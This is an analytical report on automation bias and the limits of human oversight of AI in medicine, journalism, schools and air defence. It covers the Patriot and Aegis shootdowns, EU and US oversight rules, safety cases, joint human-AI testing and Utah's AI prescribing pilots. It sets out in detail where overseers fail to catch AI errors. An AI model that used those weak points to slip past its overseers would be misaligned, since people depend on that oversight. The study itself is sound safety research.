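Friction takes less time if people apply it selectively. Suppose a teacher has 200 AI-suggested marks and needs three minutes to check each one carefully. Checking them all takes ten hours. If the software labels 40 of them as doubtful, checking only those takes two hours. But if those 40 contain 70% of the wrong marks, the other 30% of the wrong marks go unchecked.

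A missile crew can decide beforehand when to let the system fire, and can run drills in which the AI gives wrong identifications. Officers doing desk work have time to use the same measures as doctors.

### Remedies by sector

The table covers professionals who use AI at work, except where it mentions pupils. "Untested" means none of the studies described here tested the remedy in that sector. Armies in particular may have run unpublished tests.

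| | Healthcare | Journalism | Education | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanations** | Tested: step-by-step reasoning helped, a list of diagnoses did not | Untested | Tested and did not help | Untested |
| **Displayed confidence** | Tested and helped, combined with a general accuracy figure | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| **Own judgement first** | Tested and did not help in psychiatric emergencies | Untested | Untested | Untested |
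| **Training in AI's limits** | Untested against no training | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| **Redesigned work** | Tested and helped in breast screening | Untested | Tested and helped pupils, but not tested for teachers | Untested |

Fourteen of the table's 20 cells are untested, including every cell for journalism and defence. These gaps leave the four-part test incomplete, because no remedy in the table has reduced the same failure in two sectors. They are not evidence that a remedy would fail or that a sector has a different mechanism.

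Of the remedies, explanations come closest to allowing a real comparison between sectors, and the results differ. Written reasons made tutors more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, while step-by-step reasoning had no clear effect of that kind on radiologists. This could mean the two groups follow wrong advice for different reasons, but it could equally reflect the radiologists' greater experience, the type of question or the quality of the explanations.

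If a remedy succeeds in a hospital, a newspaper therefore has good reason to test it, but still needs to run its own trial. A newsroom could have half its editors listen to the recording of an interview before they see an AI draft, and give the rest the draft and recording together. If the editors who listen first miss fewer misquotations planted in the draft, the remedy works in journalism. A hospital could run a similar trial with doctors, using heart tracings and the software's diagnoses. Success in both trials would be the first direct evidence that editors and doctors accept wrong outputs for the same reason.

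## The argument that a human in the loop makes the system safe

Few of these remedies have been tested in trials, and organisations often give a simpler assurance that the system is safe because a human is in the loop. Strictly, a person is "in the loop" if the AI's output takes no effect until they approve it. Many people also use the phrase for someone who only watches the system and can interrupt it, which engineers call being "on the loop".

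The argument is that an AI will sometimes be wrong, but a person is there to correct it, so its mistakes will not do harm. This conclusion depends on six further premises about the overseer:

1. She has the authority to intervene, and her intervention takes effect.
2. She has the information she needs.
3. She has enough time.
4. She can recognise an error.
5. She is willing to act on what she sees.
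6. She stays able to do all this over months of use.

If any one of these premises fails, the error gets through. Suppose each premise holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold. The overseer then stops 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the AI's errors. Even at 98% for each premise, she misses about one error in nine.

### Where each premise is weakest

School staff can usually overrule software, so their authority seems secure, but an intervention also has to reach everyone acting on the software's output. In Baltimore County, police drew their guns on a student after safety officials had already cancelled the false alert.

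Journalists often lack information because sources are confidential. McClatchy said this was why an editor didn't notice that an AI tool had mixed up several women's allegations. If so, even a very careful reading of the draft would not have revealed the mistake.

Air-defence crews have the least time to intervene, sometimes about a minute. They also have a strong reason not to, because a crew that wrongly holds fire may be killed by the missile it mistook for a false alarm.

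Errors are hardest to recognise in parts of medicine. When the AI suggested a wrong category for a mammogram, inexperienced radiologists usually chose a wrong category too, even though they had the image in front of them.

Medicine also provides a clear case of human oversight weakening with repeated use. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s that often halted with a poorly explained error message. Operators had to press "P" to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day without checking for a problem. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

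### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He argues that the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works at lower altitudes where targets are harder to identify. The Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step of the response. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992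 paper, but the Army went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system mistook a British Tornado returning to base for an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

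The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry that found many contributing causes:

- The system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
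- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had followed their rules. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded they had fired in "perceived self-defense". The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time, poor information and training that discouraged doubt.

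Commanders responded by adding a human check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, his order was in effect a command to fire. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The Patriot missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

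An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley had predicted such accidents, so he is not a neutral witness, but the British inquiry reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

The Air Force then took over the authority to approve every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. A battery often has too little time to ask another organisation for permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

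### The same technology in the Navy

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system. The report, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the two systems as having almost the same automatic functions but different rules and training.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
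|---|---|---|
| **Automatic firing** | Available, and a person can halt it | Available, and a person can halt it |
| **Usual practice** | Guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track |
| **Training** | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that IFF equipment may be faulty, and emphasis on the crew's responsibility |
| **Best-known accidents** | Two friendly aircraft in 2003, with three deaths | An Iranian airliner in 1988, with nearly 300 deaths |

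In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required an operator to confirm the shot, and the operator did. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner after disregarding their system's correct identification of it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies can make automation bias more or less likely, but that neither the Army's approach nor the Navy's removes the risk.

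The comparison shows that a buyer cannot tell from the technology alone how people will oversee it. It cannot show which approach is safer, because the accidents happened 15 years apart in different conditions and Kahn and colleagues do not say how many targets each system's crews identified correctly.

On 22 December 2024, a month after their report appeared, another Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The Navy later found the same software problem on other ships. The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group.

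Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the battle watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists as one of the causes a lack of "forceful backup", a Navy term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

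A preference for human judgement can protect a crew from trusting a machine too much, but it helps much less when the human is misinformed. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned crews that IFF equipment might be faulty, but told them to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it gave no correct response and time was short. A crew following that instruction could target a friendly aircraft because of an equipment fault, even if they knew such faults were possible.

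### What official rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system, and they should remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations using such systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

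Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing an output and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. Knowing about automation bias may not help overseers much either, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amendments also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in developing that knowledge.

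The Act excludes purely military systems. The main American policy for those is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon kept that phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. Because the directive is a department policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The directive also requires realistic testing, training and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. But it does not define "appropriate", partly because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations.

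Hawley's experience suggests how such a phrase can come to require very little. For about 20 years, systems like Patriot had to remain under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. He writes that developers and commanders considered the requirement met even if someone did little more than sit at the controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress would know when a weapon is most likely to fail.

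News organisations mostly write their own rules. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material. This standard is demanding because journalists must verify such material before publishing it, but it does not give them time to do so. The AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Act does not specify how thorough the review must be, so a publisher might avoid disclosure with a quick read.

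Official guidance for schools is similarly general. In 2023 the US Department of Education recommended keeping humans in the loop and compared good educational AI to an electric bicycle, which the rider still steers. The comparison leaves unclear whether a teacher must read an essay before confirming the mark an AI suggests. In England, government guidance makes the person who produces a document, and their organisation, responsible for its quality whatever tools they used, but this rule does not explain how they should find mistakes.

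### Whether oversight rules can do harm

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies call for. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because agencies and vendors can point to a human overseer without fixing the underlying problems.

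An invented example shows how this could happen even if the overseer does some good. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year:

| | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| **Staff without AI** | 600 |
| **AI alone** | 1,000 |
| **AI with an overseer who corrects 30% of its errors** | 700 |

The overseer prevents 300 of the AI's errors, but claimants are still worse off because the agency makes 100 more wrong decisions than it did before adopting the AI. The promise of oversight led to those extra wrong decisions if the agency would have rejected the AI without it, but if the agency would have adopted the AI anyway, oversight reduced the number of wrong decisions by 300.

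Green's second objection therefore depends partly on what agencies would do without oversight rules, which is hard to learn from the rules themselves. His first objection is too sweeping if applied to every human-AI team. For example, people corrected most of an AI's errors when classifying pictures of birds, though they did much worse with fake hotel reviews.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before an agency could go ahead.

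*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accepts that human oversight can create an illusion of control, but tries to specify what would make it effective. The researchers, who met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, in 2025, define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough.

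Gaube and colleagues' conditions for human oversight closely match the premises of the human-in-the-loop argument. To monitor a system, overseers need access to the relevant information, and must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and a feasible option. Gaube and colleagues treat the loss of expertise over time as a further challenge, which they do not claim to have solved.

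They also distinguish the person who checks outputs in real time from people who review the system's performance over a longer period, and from those who enforce rules and contracts. This distinction is probably the most useful part of their reply to Green. The Patriot crew had a minute to question one classification, but the people who set the criteria for anti-radiation missiles could have narrowed those criteria before the war. A nurse can dismiss one false sepsis alert, while a hospital can turn the alerts off, as the University of Michigan did in 2020.

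Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These exercises show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether using it reduces harm, and none covered journalism, education or weapons.

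### When imperfect oversight is worth having

An overseer who catches only half of an AI's harmful errors can still prevent a great deal of harm if she introduces few errors of her own and nobody drops another safeguard because she is there. Suppose an AI would make 100 harmful errors a year, better testing would remove 60 of them, and an overseer would catch half of any that remained. Then 20 errors would do harm with both safeguards, 40 with testing alone, and 50 with the overseer alone. A manager who skipped the testing because a human was in the loop would therefore have chosen the weaker safeguard.

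People can also notice problems that nobody thought to test for. A nurse questioned the false diabetes diagnosis, and an Israeli intelligence officer said he had caught a system wrongly flagging people as potential militants. Such discoveries can also protect other people if whoever makes them can report them to someone able to change the system.

The case for oversight is strongest where all six premises are plausible. The example of the reporter in Bergen who checks an AI summary of his own story comes close, though his newspaper would need to test now and then whether he still catches mistakes.

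Hawley supports a high level of automation when a crew faces a large missile attack, because people who tried to control each shot could be overwhelmed. Human judgement is more useful beforehand, when commanders decide where the system may operate and what it may treat as a target.

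## Where safety assurance for human-AI teams breaks down

Anyone who decides in advance where an AI system may operate needs evidence of how people perform with it, and a safety case is meant to present that evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. With human-AI teams, the problem is often in the arguments, since a sound test result can still give little support to the claim it is used to justify.

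### A safety case for a warning tool

Imagine a hospital that wants to introduce software to warn nurses when a patient is heading for an emergency. The top claim of its safety case is that nurses using this tool miss no more emergencies than before. That claim depends on several narrower ones:

| Supporting claim | Evidence the hospital is likely to have | Where the support runs out |
|---|---|---|
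| **The tool predicts emergencies well** | Tests on stored patient records | Records cannot show how nurses respond to the predictions |
| **Nurses with the tool miss no more emergencies** | An average result from a trial | The average may hide patients about whom the tool misleads nurses |
| **The trial result still holds** | The same trial | The model, the staff or the workload may have changed |
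| **The hospital would notice a decline** | Incident reports | Nurses may not recognise or report the tool's part in a missed emergency |
| **Somebody would put it right** | Contracts and job descriptions | Each may cover only one part of the team |

The word "before" also requires a measured baseline. Many AI systems are compared with human practices that nobody formally certified, and a hospital that never counted its missed emergencies has nothing to compare the tool with. The top claim is also incomplete. A real safety case would add a limit on false alarms, because a nurse who treated every patient as an emergency would miss none.

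### Testing the AI without the people

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe an experiment that tested nurses and a warning tool together. They published the full results in the journal npj Digital Medicine in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. They worked under four conditions:

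- without AI
- with the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- with notes from the AI that highlighted relevant vital signs and other data
- with both the prediction and the notes

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and performed well if they gave high ratings to patients with an emergency and low ratings to the rest. They performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

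These percentages are changes in a performance score, not shares of emergencies missed. For example, the score could be a nurse's average concern for emergencies minus her average concern for other patients. If the score is 4 points without AI, a 120% fall takes it to −0.8, which means she is slightly more concerned about the other patients.

Testing the AI and the nurses separately would have suggested that they complemented each other, because the algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided nurses found easy. But when nurses saw a misleading prediction with one of those easy cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar that "swept everything else away", Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical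 settings* (2025).

For the hospital's safety case, this is strong evidence that accurate predictions on stored records are not enough. It is weaker evidence of how many emergencies a real ward would miss, because most participants were undergraduates, the researchers built the tools for the study, and nobody could walk over to the patient. The 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience protects people, as it seemed to protect some radiologists. The experiment also had 462 participants but only ten patient cases, so it shows much more about how nurses vary than about how cases vary.

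Defence has a similar gap. The Institute for Defense Analyses presentation *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021) stated that the Pentagon's new human-machine teams had "never gone through test and evaluation". In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) still observed that there had been extensive discussion of testing algorithms but less of testing human-machine teams.

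Some newer methods account for human oversight without testing the human reviewers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, evaluated 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. For each system, the researchers looked for the rule that sent the fewest answers to a human while bringing overall reliability up to a target, then tested that rule unchanged on new cases. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

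A hospital choosing between those systems would learn how much staff time each would take, which an accuracy score cannot show. But the calculation relies on assumptions about the human reviewer. If real clinicians are more easily misled than assumed, the 29.6% figure is too low, and the hospital will find out only by testing clinicians.

### Joint Activity Testing

Morey and colleagues have been developing a general method for such tests, Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. In outline, it works as follows:

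1. Testers collect realistic cases of rising difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it misleads.
2. They score each case for how much it challenges the team. For a warning tool, the score could be the distance between the AI's prediction and what happened to the patient.
3. People like those who will use the tool work through the cases, with and without it.
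4. Testers measure how well the person and the tool perform together on each case.
5. They plot performance against challenge, with a separate line for each version of the tool and one for people working unaided.
6. They look for the point at which performance starts to collapse, and use the shape of the line to anticipate cases they did not test.
7. The organisation accepts the tool, rejects it or pays for more development.

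The plots, which Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls Joint Performance Graphs, can distinguish tools that look equal on average. With one tool, nurses' performance might decline gradually as the predictions get worse. With another, it might stay high for most patients and then drop sharply. A sharp drop might be acceptable, if rare, on a ward that can call a doctor within a minute, but probably not on an understaffed ward at night.

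Anticipating untested cases is the most ambitious step. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, give it as a purpose of the method, since no test can cover everything that happens on a ward. But a trend line fitted to ten cases may not reveal a sharp drop in performance just beyond the hardest one, so the choice of cases matters a great deal. Analysing each handover between person and machine early in a project, as the "left shifting" method does, could help identify which failures to include.

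Morey and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than automated tests and takes expertise to plan. Before the nurse experiment, most of their laboratory's studies had only 20 to 30 participants. They are writing software and a step-by-step guide so that more people can run simple versions early in development, when changing a tool is cheaper. They also warn against only patching each failure found in testing, because a patch can introduce new faults and leaves untested ones in place. They would rather help people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

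An outside review, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), calls this group's work promising but "not yet definitive". That seems fair, because the evidence that the method is useful comes mostly from its inventors, whose university offers it to industry. A stronger test would use the method to rank several tools and then check whether the ranking predicted how nurses performed with each tool on real wards.

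### Averages that hide the cases where the AI misleads

A hospital can draw the wrong conclusion even from a test of the whole team if it looks only at the overall result. The following figures are invented, but their pattern resembles that of the nurse experiment. Without the AI, nurses miss 20% of the emergencies it would predict correctly and 10% of those where it would mislead them. With the AI, they miss 10% of the first group and 60% of the second.

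| For every 1,000 emergencies | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergencies where the AI misleads** | 100 | 250 |
| **Missed without the tool** | 190 | 175 |
| **Missed with the tool** | 150 | 225 |
| **Missed with the tool, where the AI misleads** | 60 | 150 |

Hospital A could truthfully report that the tool had reduced missed emergencies by 21% overall. But among patients about whom the AI misleads nurses, the tool has raised missed emergencies from 10 to 60. If those patients share a condition or a background, the hospital has made care worse for a particular group, and the overall figure does not show this.

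Whether that is acceptable is partly an ethical question, which the top claim as worded doesn't address. A hospital might decide that 40 fewer missed emergencies justify the tool anyway. It might also add a claim that no identifiable group of patients is worse off, and switch off the predictions for any group that is.

An ordinary trial is poorly suited to finding such groups. In Hospital A, a trial with 200 emergencies would include only about 20 in which the AI misled nurses. Testers therefore have to seek such cases out, as Morey and colleagues recommend, and report the results for them separately. The safety case also needs an estimate of how often these cases occur, which has to come from another source because a deliberately difficult set of cases can't be used to measure frequency.

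With these miss rates, the tool reduces missed emergencies only if the AI misleads nurses in fewer than about one emergency in six, so the hospital can monitor how often this happens. Hospital B is above that threshold, even though it uses the same software as Hospital A and its nurses react in the same way. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* argues that a hospital that buys AI without checking its fit to local conditions may add safety risks.

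### Evidence that expires

Hospital A could become like Hospital B if its patients change or the supplier updates the model. An organisation that builds on another company's language model often cannot freeze the version it tested, which undermines a safety case written for a fixed system. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings called AI maintenance a major and often overlooked risk. Her example was the self-driving car company Cruise, which expanded in San Francisco before its cars had enough training on articulated buses.

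The people also change. They check a reliable AI less closely, and automation can make their remaining work more stressful. Another speaker at the workshop, Cristina Banks, described a call centre that automated its easy calls to save time. The staff became more stressed because the easy calls had been their only rest between hard ones. A warning tool could also make nurses more stressed if the hospital used it to take over routine monitoring, or cut staff because the trial had gone well. The trial would then have tested nurses who had more colleagues or an easier mix of work than the nurses whose safety record it was supposed to predict.

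Repeating a joint test after every change is rarely possible. If the test takes six months and the supplier updates the model every three months, the evidence always applies to an older version. Defence may face an even shorter cycle, because in January 2026 the US defence secretary ordered an arrangement with suppliers to make new models available within 30 days of public release.

A cheaper approach is to check for changes in the model and in the nurses separately. The nurses in a joint test respond to what the tool displays, so a hospital could keep the test cases and run each new version of the model on them. If the display and predictions are nearly the same, the nurses' earlier responses remain informative. If the new version misleads on different patients, the hospital needs new human results for those patients only. To detect changes in the nurses themselves, the hospital would have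 to repeat a few cases with current staff, perhaps once a year and after any large cut in staffing.

Published trials should at least identify what they tested. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, the SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI guidelines for reporting trials of medical AI emphasise the software's version, how people interact with it and shifts in the data. Readers can then tell when the evidence is out of date, but someone still has to produce new evidence.

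### Errors that nobody reports

Organisations usually learn from incident reports that a safety case is no longer true. Staff must recognise a tool's part in an incident and then report it, and a warning tool makes both steps less reliable. Suppose the tool contributes to 60 missed emergencies in a year. Staff recognise its part in only 20 of them, because a patient rated low risk triggers no alarm to investigate. They report half of those, so the hospital receives ten reports. The next year such cases double to 120, but the nurses are busier and again recognise only 20, so the hospital still receives ten reports.

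David Bates, a Harvard patient-safety researcher, told the National Academies' workshop that medicine often relies on spontaneous reports of harm, which reduce harm less than they should. He cited a study in which about one in four hospital patients suffered some harm from their care. Banks pointed out that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report accidents. Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams talk about mistakes, said that other obstacles include a strict hierarchy and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative.

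Those obstacles to reporting may be worse with AI. A nurse who reports that the tool misled her also admits that she missed an emergency. A hospital could get more reports by promising not to punish staff who report honestly, but that helps only with errors that somebody has noticed.

To find the others, the hospital has to look for them without waiting for a report. It could check what the tool displayed in the hours before every patient emergency. Bates hoped software would eventually detect harm automatically in a similar way. But monitoring can distort behaviour. The psychologist Tara Behrend described surgical students whose AI-based training system recorded their mistakes. They were so afraid of making any that they performed unnaturally, which made the training less effective. The hospital should therefore keep checks on the tool separate from assessments of individual nurses.

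### How much a few hundred prescriptions can show

A pilot in Utah uses a more direct safeguard. A physician reviews what the AI does, and the review loosens as experience accumulates. The pilot began in October 2026 and lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists it as one of three new AI pilots in the state, alongside others for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy.

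*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, they check a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser instead said the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients.

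Suppose the physicians find no errors in *n* patients. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of this is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% for error rates up to about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians use as a 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the physicians catch only half of the errors, the bound doubles.

| No errors found in | Upper bound if physicians catch every error | Upper bound if they catch half |
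|---|---|---|
| **100 patients** | 3% | 6% |
| **500 patients** | 0.6% | 1.2% |

A clean record is thus compatible with a fair number of mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error in 1% of cases, there would still be a 37% chance that it made none in the first 100 patients. If physicians caught only half of the errors, the chance that they would find none in those patients would be 61%. Even a clean record over 500 patients would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%, which would mean up to 120 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients.

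The calculation is valid only if later patients resemble the early ones and the share of errors that physicians catch is known. The second condition is harder to meet. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may anchor on it, and a misleading photograph could fool both the physician and the AI. Nolla could measure the catch rate by planting known errors in the review queue, as Evans and colleagues planted cancers among ordinary mammograms.

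The company says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If the test found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.03%, far lower than the pilot's first stages can establish. But such a test evaluates only the AI and doesn't measure how carefully a physician reads the eightieth acne recommendation she receives in a week.

The weekly sample in the last stage has to detect a decline in the AI's accuracy. If physicians checked 20 cases a week, the AI's error rate rose to 2% and they caught half of the errors in those cases, they would find an error in about 18% of weeks and take five or six weeks on average to find the first. During that time, patients outside the sample would receive whatever the AI prescribed.

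Other Utah pilots measure agreement with physicians. Doctronic says its prescription-renewal AI matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Another company, Legion, must exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests before moving to a second stage, in which physicians review 1,000 requests retrospectively and agreement must exceed 99%, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Explicit thresholds are better than just counting patients, because a bad result can stop the expansion. But Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. High agreement is also reassuring only if the physicians would have disagreed with a bad decision.

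The better argument for the acne pilot is that its safeguards limit the harm an error could do. The AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and anything else goes to a clinician. Patients have weekly check-ins, and those who are not improving move to a clinician. A 1% error rate may be tolerable under those conditions. Nolla's adviser would like to extend the service to patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in areas such as influenza and urinary tract infections. Each extension would need its own argument, because a good record of prescribing acne creams does not show that the AI can recognise a kidney infection.

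### Nobody has the duty to assure the whole team

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its own activities. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause, and it needs written approval to change the safety protocol. The state explicitly does not endorse the technology. Nolla sends the office monthly reports that include the number of patients served and any outcomes observed.

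These are real constraints, and the liability rule gives Nolla a reason to look for errors. But Nolla hopes to expand the service and also collects most of the evidence on whether it should. The office could get independent evidence from the auditors it vets under the agreement if it had them check the physicians' reviews as well as the company's totals.

The dispute over Doctronic shows how responsibility for judging safety can be split between a medical board and an AI office. Utah's medical licensing board challenged the pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. The AI office declined to suspend the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the office found the system to be "operating safely at the standard of care" and noted that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. The state's reply to the board, Utah Department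 of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), adds that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for one. If the safety finding depends partly on physician oversight, it cannot support a later phase with less oversight.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that legislation assigns duties to American safety regulators by sector. One agency covers safety at work and another covers vehicles. Even within one hospital, responsibility for a human-AI team can be divided in a way that leaves gaps. The supplier is responsible for the software, a licensing board for the nurse's qualifications, and managers for how many patients she has. Each could meet its obligations without anyone checking whether the nurse still notices emergencies when using that software with that many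 patients.

Regulation can even require less evidence because a human is involved. Since 2016, American law has exempted some clinical software from the rules on medical devices if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The nurse experiment casts doubt on the reasoning behind the exemption, although the exemption may well not cover a tool that analyses vital signs. The nurses could see the vital signs, with helpful notes, and still followed misleading predictions. Morey and colleagues make a related criticism of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for human oversight but does not examine how AI shapes the overseer's decisions.

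Making one person or organisation responsible for assuring the team's safety would help. Cummings proposed that every organisation using AI that could cause harm should have a chief AI officer. That person would need the authority to change staffing as well as software. The University of York has published safety requirements for clinicians who supervise AI. These cover part of the human side, including practice to maintain clinical skills and training to counter over-reliance. They are useful, but a record that nurses attended the training is not evidence that they now catch the tool's mistakes.

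### What each sector requires

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems (2025)* notes that established fields developed their testing regimes in response to their own crises. Each regime is therefore good at catching the kind of failure that prompted it. The table summarises the main requirements, mostly using British rules.

| | Before use | After deployment | Main gap for human-AI teams |
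|---|---|---|---|
| **Healthcare** | Makers of medical devices need evidence for the intended use. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require safety cases from the manufacturer and from the organisation deploying the software | Device makers must monitor their products and report serious incidents, under stricter British rules since June 2025. NHS organisations keep a log of hazards | Evidence often concerns the software more than the staff using it |
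| **Defence** | JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on AI, requires teams to assess and manage its risks. Systems that could endanger people need a safety case | Teams keep the safety case up to date, and the services investigate accidents | Secrecy, and few chances to observe real combat |
| **Education** | Schools check data protection and suitability when they buy. The Department for Education publishes safety standards for generative AI products, which it expanded in January 2026 | Pupils can appeal some marks, but schools have no general system for reporting AI errors | No routine test of teachers using the tool |
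| **Journalism** | Editors decide. No regulator approves newsroom tools | Publications that belong to the press regulator IPSO must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and prominently | Errors that no reader notices, and errors caught before publication |

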